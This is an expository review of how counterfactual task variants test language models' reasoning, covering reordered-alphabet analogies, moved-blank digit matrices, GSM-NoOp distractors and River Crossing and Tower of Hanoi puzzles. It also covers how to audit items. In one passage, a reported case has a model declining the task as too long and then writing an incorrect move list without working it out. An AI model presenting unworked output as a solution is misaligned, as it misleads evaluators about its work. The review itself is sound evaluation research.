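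Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, kept the step at one and moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet. They wrote 420 items for each of these four conditions, 420 for the ordinary alphabet, and 40 for two "alphabets" of ten symbols. Every GPT prompt included the alphabet, even the ordinary one, so the presence of the list was not a confound. They recruited 136 people online and gave each person 14 items.

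Their comprehension checks were questions about which letter comes just after or before a given one. The table shows percent accuracy on these checks, counting only pairs with at least one moved letter, and on the analogies, averaged over all the alphabets.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check: letter after | 82 | 95 | 100 | not run |
| Check: letter before | not run | 75 | 97 | not run |
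| Check: symbol after | 100 | 94 | 100 | not run |
| Analogies | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 75.3 |

People's accuracy stayed roughly constant regardless of how many letters had moved, while the models' accuracy fell. GPT-4 could find neighbouring letters almost perfectly, so it could clearly follow the new order. GPT-3 scored lowest on finding the next letter but highest on the analogies, which also suggests that finding the next letter was not the main obstacle.

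GPT-3.5 was unexpectedly worse at naming the letter before a given one when two letters of the alphabet had moved (49%) than when twenty had (87%), a difference its average score hides. The model may be more likely to answer from the normal alphabet when the altered one is close to it, but the 49% is based on only 28 questions.

Accuracy fell sharply again with the symbol alphabets, but that average is not directly comparable with the others because the symbol items covered only successors and predecessors, while the letter items covered all six kinds of change. A fair comparison would use only the successor and predecessor items from the letter alphabets.

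### The reply: a problem with counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the low scores to difficulty with counting instead. They argued that a solver has to count precisely to convert the letters of a reordered alphabet into positions, and that language models were known to count badly. If they are right, the low scores would be weak evidence about analogical reasoning.

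To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The items used Hodel and West's alphabet, with steps of one and two. GPT-4 answered 600 items without code and 120 with it. For comparison, 99 people each answered six items with a step of one, and 97 others each answered six with a step of two. GPT-4 did much worse than people when it couldn't run code and about as well as they did when it could.

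The wider step made the puzzles harder for these people but not for Hodel and West's students. Practice may explain the difference. Each student solved 18 items, including ordinary ones, and saw an example that introduced the new alphabet. The example in the later experiment did not use the new alphabet.

The error counts in the reply show in more detail how GPT-4 with code performed. Each cell in the table shows correct answers out of ten.

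| Kind of change | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Add a letter at the end | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a doubled letter | 9 | 9 |
| Repair a wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |

The total is 70 out of 120, or 58%. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 67%. The comparison with people gave P = 0.496, which means only that the test found no clear difference. GPT-4 repaired none of the 20 faulty sequences as intended, but 16 of its 20 answers followed some other rule that fitted the example.

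The best evidence for the counting explanation is in the first row. On nine of the ten items with a step of two, GPT-4 used a step of one without using code to measure the step in the example, and got the answer wrong. On the tenth, it measured the step with code and answered correctly. All ten items had the same prompt and scoring, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between the two versions of GPT-4. However, the experiment didn't control when GPT-4 used code, and a single success is weak evidence.

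Webb and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that GPT-4 had seen these particular puzzles. GPT-4 with code did equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, trained before Hodel and West released their items, did about as badly as the newer one.

### What else changed besides counting

In the 2024 comparison, the two versions of GPT-4 worked under very different conditions:

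| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Give only the answer, with no explanation | Solve a puzzle |
| Working | None | Usually long, step-by-step reasoning |
| Temperature (how much answers vary) | 0 | 1 |
| Scoring | Short answers in a fixed format | The researchers read each response |
| Refusals | No special procedure | New responses until GPT-4 gave an answer |

Writing out the working could have raised the score even without code. Repeated attempts after a refusal could have raised it too, because a model is more likely to refuse items that are hard for it. The 2024 comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of counting.

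Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) partly addressed this gap in the journal version of the reply by adding a condition in which GPT-4 could reason step by step but couldn't run code. GPT-4 did better in this condition than when it gave only the answer, but still clearly worse than people and worse than it did with code. Step-by-step reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement.

They also told the version with code not to use it. Its accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 21.7% for ordinary GPT-4, so hidden instructions in the code version were not responsible for its success. The 22.5% is slightly puzzling, though, because if GPT-4 had still written out its reasoning, that should have raised its accuracy, as it did in the step-by-step condition. Perhaps it wrote less when it couldn't use code, in which case this control removed some of the written reasoning as well as the code.

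Finally, they tested counting by itself by asking GPT-4 for the distance between two letters in the reordered alphabet. The true distance was between −2 and 2, so a guesser who knew that range would score about 20%. GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, so it may have had trouble with the question as well as the counting.

This result and GPT-4's almost perfect answers about neighbouring letters can both be true, because the two tests measure different abilities. Lewis and Mitchell gave the model one letter and asked for the next, while Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how far apart they were. An analogy requires both abilities, since the solver has to recognise how the letter in the example changed and then make the same change to another letter. Neither side tested both abilities on the same model and alphabet.

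How well counting explains the results also depends on the size of the step. Nobody needs to count to find the letter after f in a printed list. Lewis and Mitchell's items all had a step of one in their simplest form, and the models did about as well as people when the task was to add the next letter. Counting is a much better explanation for the results on Hodel and West's items, where the solver often had to move two places.

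### Does the code do more than count?

When GPT-4 ran its code on qahv and qahm, it received two lists of numbers: 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. These lists form a very common type of number pattern and no longer involve the shuffled alphabet. The code did the counting, but it also turned the variant into a familiar problem, much like converting a base-9 sum to base 10.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as a strength. People also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, and GPT-4 chose the conversion on its own. As with base 9, the conversion is good evidence that the model can apply an unfamiliar rule, but poor evidence that it can reason directly about order in any set of symbols.

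They also write that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions. But in the full example printed with the 2024 version, GPT-4 worked out the rule in words, then wrote code that also carried out the final step of the analogy by adding two to the last position and assembling the answer.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the premise that these puzzles require knowing letters' numerical positions. To continue pdic, a solver only needs to know which letter comes after c, not that p is the 21st letter. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of these puzzles when developing them. This objection holds for a step of one. A step of two does require some counting, though a solver can take the next letter twice.

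### More people and harder analogies

The same study extended the experiment to 263 people and to harder analogies, in which the target string might have doubled letters (iijjkkll), run backwards, or contain distracting letters. Each such difference between the example and the target is a "generalization". The table gives percent accuracy across the ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
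|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

People's performance is clearly steady across alphabets only on the simplest items. On items with one generalization, their accuracy dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters. On the hardest items, with three generalizations, neither people's nor models' scores changed much between alphabets, but those scores were already low and had little room to fall, so their steadiness isn't evidence of robustness.

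The errors suggest that the models and people often approached the items differently. In samples of wrong answers to the simplest items, Lewis and Mitchell found that about 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models' other errors included answering from the ordinary alphabet instead of the printed one. These errors are the most direct sign that the models relied on the ordinary alphabet by default, but the researchers don't report how often they occurred. They would be easy to count automatically, since each item has a predictable answer under the ordinary alphabet.

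When GPT-4 used code, 46% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule in the 2024 version of the reply, and 38% did in the published version. This fits the idea that code removed many of the cruder mistakes, although step-by-step reasoning may also have removed some.

### Moving the blank

Counting can't explain Lewis and Mitchell's results on digit matrices. Webb and colleagues had invented these puzzles as a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes. A digit matrix has three rows of three cells and one blank:

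| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 6 |
| 1 5 | 6 3 | ? |

Here the last cell in each row combines the digits in the first two, so the blank should contain 1, 5, 6 and 3. In the original study, GPT-3 outscored 40 students on such matrices. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the digit-matrix effects with the openly available model Mixtral-8x7B, but used the original layout.

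Lewis and Mitchell either replaced the digits with other symbols or moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell. They tested 301 people, each on only one type of matrix. The table shows percent accuracy.

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

The models scored about two points lower when the digits were replaced with symbols, so it is unlikely that their original scores depended on familiar strings of digits. Because symbols have no natural order, the researchers had to leave out patterns in which the digits go up or down, so the two averages cover slightly different mixes of puzzles. The results for each type of puzzle support the same conclusion, with a small but significant fall only on logic puzzles like the one above.

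Both models' accuracy fell by about 33 points when the blank was moved, although this change requires no counting and no new alphabet. To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell asked each model where the blank was in a simple matrix, once for each of the nine cells. GPT-4 answered all nine questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered six. Nine questions are too few to establish high reliability. But confusion about the blank's location is an unlikely cause of the drop, because GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the check and its accuracy on the matrices fell no more than GPT-4's.

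Moving the blank may also have made some items harder. If the blank is in the top left corner of the matrix above, the first row allows either 1 or "1 3", and the solver needs the first column to decide. But the models also did substantially worse on puzzles with a single simple rule, such as one digit repeated along each row. People as a group did no worse with the blank moved, so a general increase in difficulty is a poor explanation for the models' lower scores.

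The most likely remaining side demand is the form of the answer. When the blank is at the end, a language model can fill it by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to use cells on both sides of it and write the missing entry out of sequence. Lewis and Mitchell asked for only the answer, as briefly as possible, so the models couldn't rearrange the matrix in writing first. They chose simple prompts because the original claim was about solving new problems without examples or other help. Their result is good evidence against that claim as stated, but it doesn't show whether the models would have solved the same matrices if allowed to work through them before answering.

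The study also included 18 story analogies, in which the solver picks which of two stories better matches a third. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% in either order. Having the model choose between labelled options removes the need to compose an answer, but it can introduce a bias based on the order of the options.

### Auxiliary task demands

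Psychologists have long known that a child may know the answer but fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They informally describe a task demand as a feature that makes a task challenging in ways unrelated to the ability under test.

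Reducing such demands makes a test a purer measure of the ability it targets, which isn't the same as making it more lenient. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Putting a sum into a story about apples changes the task demands but leaves the arithmetic as hard as before.

Hu and Frank used the digit matrices for one of their experiments. They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In the more demanding condition, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding one, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to a fixed set of answers and took the highest. (This avoids labelled options and the order bias that comes with them.) If $p_c$ is accuracy with a choice of answers and $p_w$ is accuracy when the model writes its own, the "demand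 gap" is

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}-\ln\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}.$$

On this measure, a rise from 78% to 98% is larger than one from 60% to 80%, because the first removes a much greater share of the errors.

On the matrices, the demand gap tended to be larger for smaller models, although it changed little with size in the Pythia family. The gap was also larger early in the training of one model that was followed over time. Tests of word prediction and grammar showed the same relationship with size, but it was not statistically significant on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

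These demands come from the method of testing and would affect a default task and its variant alike. The counting demand is a bigger problem because it affects mostly the variant, so it can create a gap in scores by itself. Hu and Frank's results also complicate comparisons between models. If side demands lower weaker models' scores more, the gap on a reordered alphabet could shrink from one generation to the next because newer models count better, even if they are no better at analogy.

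### How to take a side demand out

The designer should first solve an item by hand and list each ability that the variant needs but the default doesn't. For a reordered alphabet, the extra abilities are finding a neighbouring letter and recognising how far apart two letters are in the new order.

The next step is to test each ability separately, as the items require it. If the items use steps of one and two, the separate test should use both, with the same alphabets and the same model. If the main task allows only a short answer, the separate test should too. If the model passes, that demand probably doesn't explain its performance gap.

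If a model fails the comprehension check, the designer can supply the missing ability in both versions of the task. A list of neighbours (x → y, y → l, l → k and so on) would suit the alphabets better than code, because it lets a solver find the next letter, or the one after that, without converting letters to numbers. The ordinary alphabet needs its own list (a → b, b → c and so on), and the prompt, sampling and scoring should be the same in both versions.

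This gives four scores. Let $A_d$ and $A_v$ be accuracy on the default task and the variant without the aid, and $A_d^{+}$ and $A_v^{+}$ accuracy with it. The aid reduces the gap by

$$(A_d-A_v)-(A_d^{+}-A_v^{+}).$$

Suppose a model scores 90% with the ordinary alphabet and 40% with a reordered one, and that the lists raise these scores to 95% and 75%. The lists reduce the gap from 50 points to 20, and something else must explain the remaining 20. An evaluator who supplied the list only for the reordered alphabet would compare 90% with 75% and report a remaining gap of 15 points.

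In the experiment behind the counting reply, Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on reordered alphabets and compared it with people. Without scores on the ordinary alphabet, the experiment can't show how much letting the model use code would narrow the gap between ordinary and reordered alphabets. A model that matches people on average with reordered alphabets might still do far better with the ordinary one.

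An aid can also act as a hint, since a list of neighbours draws attention to the order of the letters. A third condition with a useless list of the same length, such as each letter beside its capital, would show how much of the improvement comes from the information. If the aid is code, the designer should also read it and note whether it only looks up letters or works out the answer.

The same approach suits base-9 addition. The prompt would include a table of single-digit sums, in which 7 + 6 is 14, so the model wouldn't have to work out these unfamiliar sums but would still have to do the carrying. The base-10 prompt would include its own table, in which 7 + 6 is 13.

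For the matrices, the evaluator could ask for the whole completed grid instead of the missing cell, whether the blank is at the end or elsewhere. If the 33-point loss came from having to give the answer out of sequence, this should shrink the loss, and so should letting the model write its working first in both versions.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a retest of the reordered alphabets or the moved blanks with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest work uses other items. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) tests language models and reasoning models on matrix analogies. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models scored between 83% and 91% on analogical reasoning questions, but there was no matched set of altered questions to compare those scores with.

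Reviews still rely on the old results. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) interprets the alphabet results as suggesting problems with retrieval, abstraction and restating a problem in new terms. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) repeats the finding that small variations make language models perform much worse, again based on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A press statement from the University of Amsterdam, *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), quotes Lewis and Mitchell as concluding that GPT models often rely on "superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". The moved-blank result supports a narrower conclusion, limited to 2023 models that had to answer immediately.

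Current models write out their working at length and can usually run code, so finding the second letter after f should be easy for them. A retest might well find a small gap on the alphabets. The evaluator would still need the separate look-up test and all four scores to learn whether the models had become better at analogy or only at counting.

Researchers have also begun to look for the reasoning inside the models. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) reports that some early components convert the input into abstract variables based on how its parts relate. Later components continue the pattern in those variables, and the last ones turn the result back into a word or symbol. This is evidence that a language model can handle a pattern separately from the symbols used to express it. Whether GPT-4 did this with a shuffled alphabet is unknown, because outside researchers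 can't inspect its internal workings.

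## Checking that the altered items are solvable, unambiguous and correctly scored

The controls so far work only if each altered item has exactly one right answer and the scorer recognises it. Editing often breaks these conditions, even in base-9 addition. If a designer takes 27 + 69 from a base-10 test and adds "in base 9", the sum has no answer, because 9 isn't a digit in base 9. The instruction "add 27 and 62 in base 9" has two readings. If the numbers are already in base 9, the answer is 100, but if they are in base 10 and only the answer should be in base 9, it is 108. Scoring can also fail. A model might reply "100 in base 9, which is 81 in base 10", and a program that takes the last number as the answer would read 10 and mark the reply wrong.

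People have usually used familiar test questions for years, so they have found many of the mistakes. The parts of a familiar question also fit together, as when the total in a school problem about sharing sweets divides evenly. An editor who changes one part can easily overlook another that depended on it, as happened with the answer key to LogiQAte's family puzzle.

These faults don't average out, because a faulty item usually costs a good solver a mark and seldom gives it one. Let $q$ be the share of variants that are faulty, $A$ a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and $g$ the share of faulty items on which it gets the mark anyway. Its measured score is

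$$(1-q)A+qg,$$

so the faults widen the gap by $q(A-g)$. If 10% of the variants are faulty, and the model gets 95% of the sound items and 5% of the faulty ones marked right, the faults alone add 9 points to the gap.

### How to audit the items

An audit starts with solving every variant again without looking at the answer key. A program should do this wherever the rules allow. Arithmetic takes a few lines of code, and if a puzzle has a limited number of arrangements, the program can search them all. At least two people should solve each word problem separately. They should write down an answer, not just judge whether the question is clear, because a reader who has settled on one interpretation often doesn't notice another.

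The designer then records every disagreement between two solvers, or between a solver and the key, along with its cause. The key may be wrong, the question may have a second reading, or the solver may have made a mistake. Reviewing the items on which a strong model's answer differs from the key, as Huang and colleagues did, finds errors with little effort, but it misses any that the model and the key share. If most of the solvers who disagree with the key give the same answer, the question either has a second reading or makes a particular mistake likely, and someone has to read it to find out which.

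When test items are generated from templates, both the templates and the resulting questions need checking. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, checked both for their main set of school mathematics questions. They used software to confirm that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and they read ten random questions per template. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two of their models answered correctly.

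These are good checks, but they can miss faulty questions. If one in 20 of a template's questions has a fault, there is a 60% chance that a sample of ten will include none of the faulty ones. And with about 25 models in the study, two will usually happen to interpret an ambiguous question the same way as the answer key.

The designer should audit the default items by the same standard as the variants, and drop both members of a pair if either is faulty. Suppose a model can solve every sound item, but 4% of the default items and 12% of the variants are faulty, and it loses the mark on every faulty item. It scores 96% and 88%, an 8-point gap caused entirely by the faulty items. If the designer removes only the faulty variants, the scores become 96% and 100%, and the model seems to do better on the variants.

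The designer can test the scorer by giving it correct answers in several formats and reading a sample of the replies it rejects. The designer should also publish the items, the answer key, the models' full replies and the discarded items with the reasons for discarding them, so that other people can find faults the designer missed.

### GSM-NoOp: is the added clause really irrelevant?

The most quoted result of Mirzadeh and colleagues comes from GSM-NoOp, a version of their questions with an added clause that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing.) In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

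The table shows percent accuracy for five of the models, all from 2024, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without really understanding them. This follows only if the clauses added to the problems are clearly irrelevant, and the paper doesn't describe any check that they are.

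The three questions printed in the paper each have one defensible answer. In one, the smaller kiwis still count as kiwis. In another, someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3 and plans to donate some of each. The loaves cost $60 more than the muffins regardless of the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, the difference for the items kept. The third question asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, which is hard to defend.

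But the wording of all three questions makes the clause seem relevant. "But" suggests that the small kiwis are an exception, and "if" and "assuming that" normally introduce a condition the solver should use. School problems also rarely contain a number the solver doesn't need. So a model that used the clause may have been guessing what the questioner meant.

One of the paper's experiments counts against this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight worked examples with examples from other GSM-NoOp questions, whose solutions ignore the added clause. If the models failed only because the wording left it unclear how to treat such clauses, these examples should have helped. But Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Misleading wording is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for these two models, although both are small and may be poor at learning from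 examples.

### The 2026 audit of new GSM-NoOp items

Apple has never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so nobody else can audit them. Researchers who reran the test in March 2026, as described on the forum LessWrong, had to make their own. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the three printed examples and had it write a clause, meant to be irrelevant, for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which produced 945 usable items. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

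The researchers kept only the 117 items (12%) whose added clause GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant. One of these mentions a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, but the question is about a smaller order. In one discarded item, a review had confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A solver could reasonably change the player's total because of this, but the new total would be wrong under an answer key that ignores the clause.

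On all 945 items, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. On the 117 audited items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

A sample of 117 is large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of 3 or 4. The margin of error at about 95% accuracy is roughly 4 points either way, and somewhat more because several items share a template. The rerun is therefore good evidence that these models can ignore a plainly irrelevant clause. It is weaker evidence about the original study, because the new questions may differ from the old ones. The drop before the audit was similar to the original study's, which suggests that the two sets are alike, but only GPT-4o was tested in both studies.

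The two auditing models also agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.32 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). If the kappa refers to the decision to keep an item, the auditors differed mostly in how strict they were. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the items and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and rates that far apart would have limited kappa to about 0.40 even if Claude had kept every item that GPT-5.5 kept. The poor agreement is also less damaging because the drop disappeared whichever auditor's labels the researchers used.

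A more serious worry is that the filter may have kept the distractors that are easiest to ignore. Another clause that passed says that four of the boys in a question are siblings of some of the girls, which would lead hardly anyone to change the count. Language models decided which clauses were ambiguous, and a clause that misleads one model is one that another model is likely to classify as relevant. The filter could therefore have removed clear but tempting clauses, such as the one about small kiwis, along with the ambiguous ones. If so, the drop would disappear even for models that are easily misled.

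Testing the items on people could help separate these explanations. One group would solve the items, and the designer would keep those on which nearly everyone gave the same answer. A second group would rate how tempting each clause is. A large drop in model accuracy on the clear but tempting items would support the original claim, while a small drop would suggest that ambiguity caused most of the original one.

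### *The Illusion of Thinking*: a river that nobody can cross

Impossible questions are a more serious problem than ambiguous ones, which some solvers will still get right. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) replaced familiar mathematics tests with four puzzles that they could enlarge while keeping the rules the same. The puzzles avoid published questions, and software can check every move. They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and found that accuracy fell to zero in every puzzle beyond a certain size. They took this "collapse" as evidence that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities.

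One of the puzzles is River Crossing, in which $N$ actors and their $N$ agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger ones. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution with a three-person boat.

A boat for three can get all $N$ pairs across only if $N$ is at most five. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, or they would be with a rival agent. Both banks then hold only complete pairs. The boat can take one pair across, but a pair has to bring it back, so moving pair by pair makes no progress. The agents therefore need one large crossing to start and another to finish. The first takes at most three agents over. Once a pair has brought the boat back, at most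 two agents are on the far bank, and the other $N-2$ have to cross together. They fit in the boat only if $N-2\le 3$, so $N\le 5$.

A designer who doesn't see the proof can write a program to check whether the puzzle has a solution. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, gives the number of possible arrangements of people and boat for $N$ pairs as $2^{2N+1}$, many of them unsafe. For six pairs that is only 8,192. The program starts with everyone on the left bank, lists every safe arrangement that one crossing can reach, and repeats this from each new arrangement until it finds no more. If no arrangement on the list has everyone on the right bank, the puzzle has no solution.

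The original scoring gave a model zero on these puzzles whether it wrote illegal moves or correctly explained that no solution existed. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues left out puzzles with six or more pairs, saying that a boat for four changes the puzzle's structure. They add that their main finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. This reply is fair, since the impossible puzzles added meaningless zeros to the results but didn't cause the failures on smaller puzzles.

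The solvable puzzles had weaknesses too. The prompt's example of the answer format is a complete solution for two pairs, so a model could solve the two-pair puzzle by copying it. In a two-pair attempt printed in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the constraint was unclear to it, then wrongly flagged a legal crossing. Shojaee and colleagues present this as a failure to understand and verify constraints. A comprehension check would have shown how many errors on larger puzzles came from misreading the rule.

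### A joke that was partly right

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that pointed out the impossible crossings, is the best-known objection. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Alex Lawsen later explained that the comment was a joke full of errors and not a genuine rebuttal. In a passage quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen describes intending it as obvious satire, then hearing from a researcher that many conference submissions are about as good.

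Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that language models can reason, uses the joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* to argue that Apple's findings still stand. The comment's origin matters a good deal for claims that rest on the writers' word, but not for the impossible crossings, which anyone can check.

One of these concerns the Tower of Hanoi, another of the four puzzles. Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reported "very high accuracy" without giving figures. They admit they ran too few trials for a firm result. The test also changes the task, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model may well have memorized, and writing it doesn't show that the model can carry out the moves.

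Opus and Lawsen also argued that models failed because the required answers were too long. Solving the puzzle with $N$ discs takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 32,767 for 15. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Opus and Lawsen estimated that the largest puzzle whose solution fits within this limit has seven or eight discs, which is about where the models began to fail.

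This calculation is wrong because it squares the number of moves, as if a model had to write out the whole list again at every move. The prompt asks for a complete list with each solution a model considers, not with each move. At the comment's estimate of five tokens per move, one list takes about 41,000 tokens for 13 discs and 82,000 for 14. At ten tokens per move, the limit would fall between 12 and 13 discs. Length therefore made the largest puzzles impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 discs. But length can't explain failures at eight discs, where the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

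A length limit can still affect a model before it runs out of space. Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran part of the experiment. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then wrote an incorrect list of moves without working them out. The scoring program recorded this as a failed solution, although the model had declined the task. Reading the replies would have revealed this, and Chan recommends doing so for any surprising result.

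Chan's post also points out several errors in the comment and gives one of the better arguments for Apple's view. Models seemed to do much better on the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two when Chan called it "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", its more common names. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their working hadn't reached it, which suggests that they had memorized a solution. Chan reported this informally, without figures. "Jealous husbands" is the fairer comparison, because it has the same rule as the version with actors and agents. The usual rule for missionaries and cannibals is looser, since it only compares the numbers in each group.

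### What survived on solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, with two to 100 pairs. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, so failing at three pairs was a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general.

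It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but a boat that size allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without any search. The result shows that Gemini could keep up a routine for a long time, but it provides little evidence about planning.

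The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini used the most tokens on these and succeeded least often. These puzzles have few solutions and no single routine that works for every number of pairs, so they test planning better than the 100-pair puzzle does. The difficulty of River Crossing evidently depends more on the boat's capacity than on the number of people, and a graph of accuracy against the number of pairs can't show this.

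Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi task across several prompts. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for the next few moves, so no single answer came near the output limit. Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs. This is good evidence that length wasn't the only problem, though splitting the task may have added an extra demand, since the model probably had to work out its place in the overall plan again at every prompt. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four discs on, usually because they made legal moves that only shifted discs back and forth.

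Reasoning models of early 2025 often failed to carry out a few hundred simple moves without error, and some failed at a river crossing of 11 moves. The impossible crossings and the very long lists of moves add nothing to that evidence, so the original finding holds only in a narrower form than the headlines suggested.

### Scoring "this cannot be solved"

Before any model sees a variant, the designer should have a proof or a program showing that it is solvable. A search is enough for small puzzles. Large ones, such as those with 100 pairs, have too many arrangements to search, but a routine that always works also proves that they are solvable. The designer should also run a known solution through the scorer, within the length limit the models will have. This check would have caught both the impossible crossings and the longest Hanoi puzzles.

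The scorer also needs a category for the reply that no solution exists, in case the designer has created an impossible item by mistake. It is better still to include some impossible items on purpose. The designer should then state in the prompts for both the default task and the variant that an item may have no solution, since solvers will otherwise reasonably assume that there is one.

| Model's reply | Solvable item | Impossible item |
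|---|---|---|
| Legal moves that reach the goal | Correct | Cannot occur, so check the scorer and the proof |
| "This has no solution" | Wrong | Correct |
| Illegal moves, or moves that miss the goal | Wrong | Wrong |
| Declines because the answer is too long, or is cut off | Count separately | Count separately |

Accuracy on solvable and impossible items should be reported separately, because a model that always answers "no solution" would get every impossible item right. The impossible items should also look like the solvable ones. River-crossing puzzles with a three-person boat are a good example, since five pairs can cross and six cannot, although a model's training data may include the fact that five is the limit.

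The sum 27 + 69 can be used as a deliberately impossible item in base 9. A model that applies the rule should point out that 69 isn't a base-9 number, while a model that ignores the base will answer 96.

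## Using people to test whether the variant is harder

A designer can match two versions of a task on every feature they list and still miss one that affects difficulty. The two monster puzzles have equally long solutions, but people took twice as long to solve one as the other. Giving both versions of a task to people can reveal such a difference even if nobody knows its cause. If people score about the same on both versions and a model scores much lower on the variant, it is less likely that the model scored lower because the variant is harder in general, since a hidden extra step or a confusing question would probably have lowered people's scores too.

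Let $A_d$ and $A_v$ be a model's accuracy on the default task and the variant, and $H_d$ and $H_v$ people's accuracy on the same items. The part of the model's gap that the human gap doesn't account for is

$$(A_d-A_v)-(H_d-H_v).$$

If a model's score falls from 90% to 60% on the variant and people's falls from 85% to 80%, extra difficulty might explain about 5 points of the model's 30-point drop. This is only a rough guide, because the same extra difficulty may lower their scores by different amounts, especially if one score is close to 0% or 100%.

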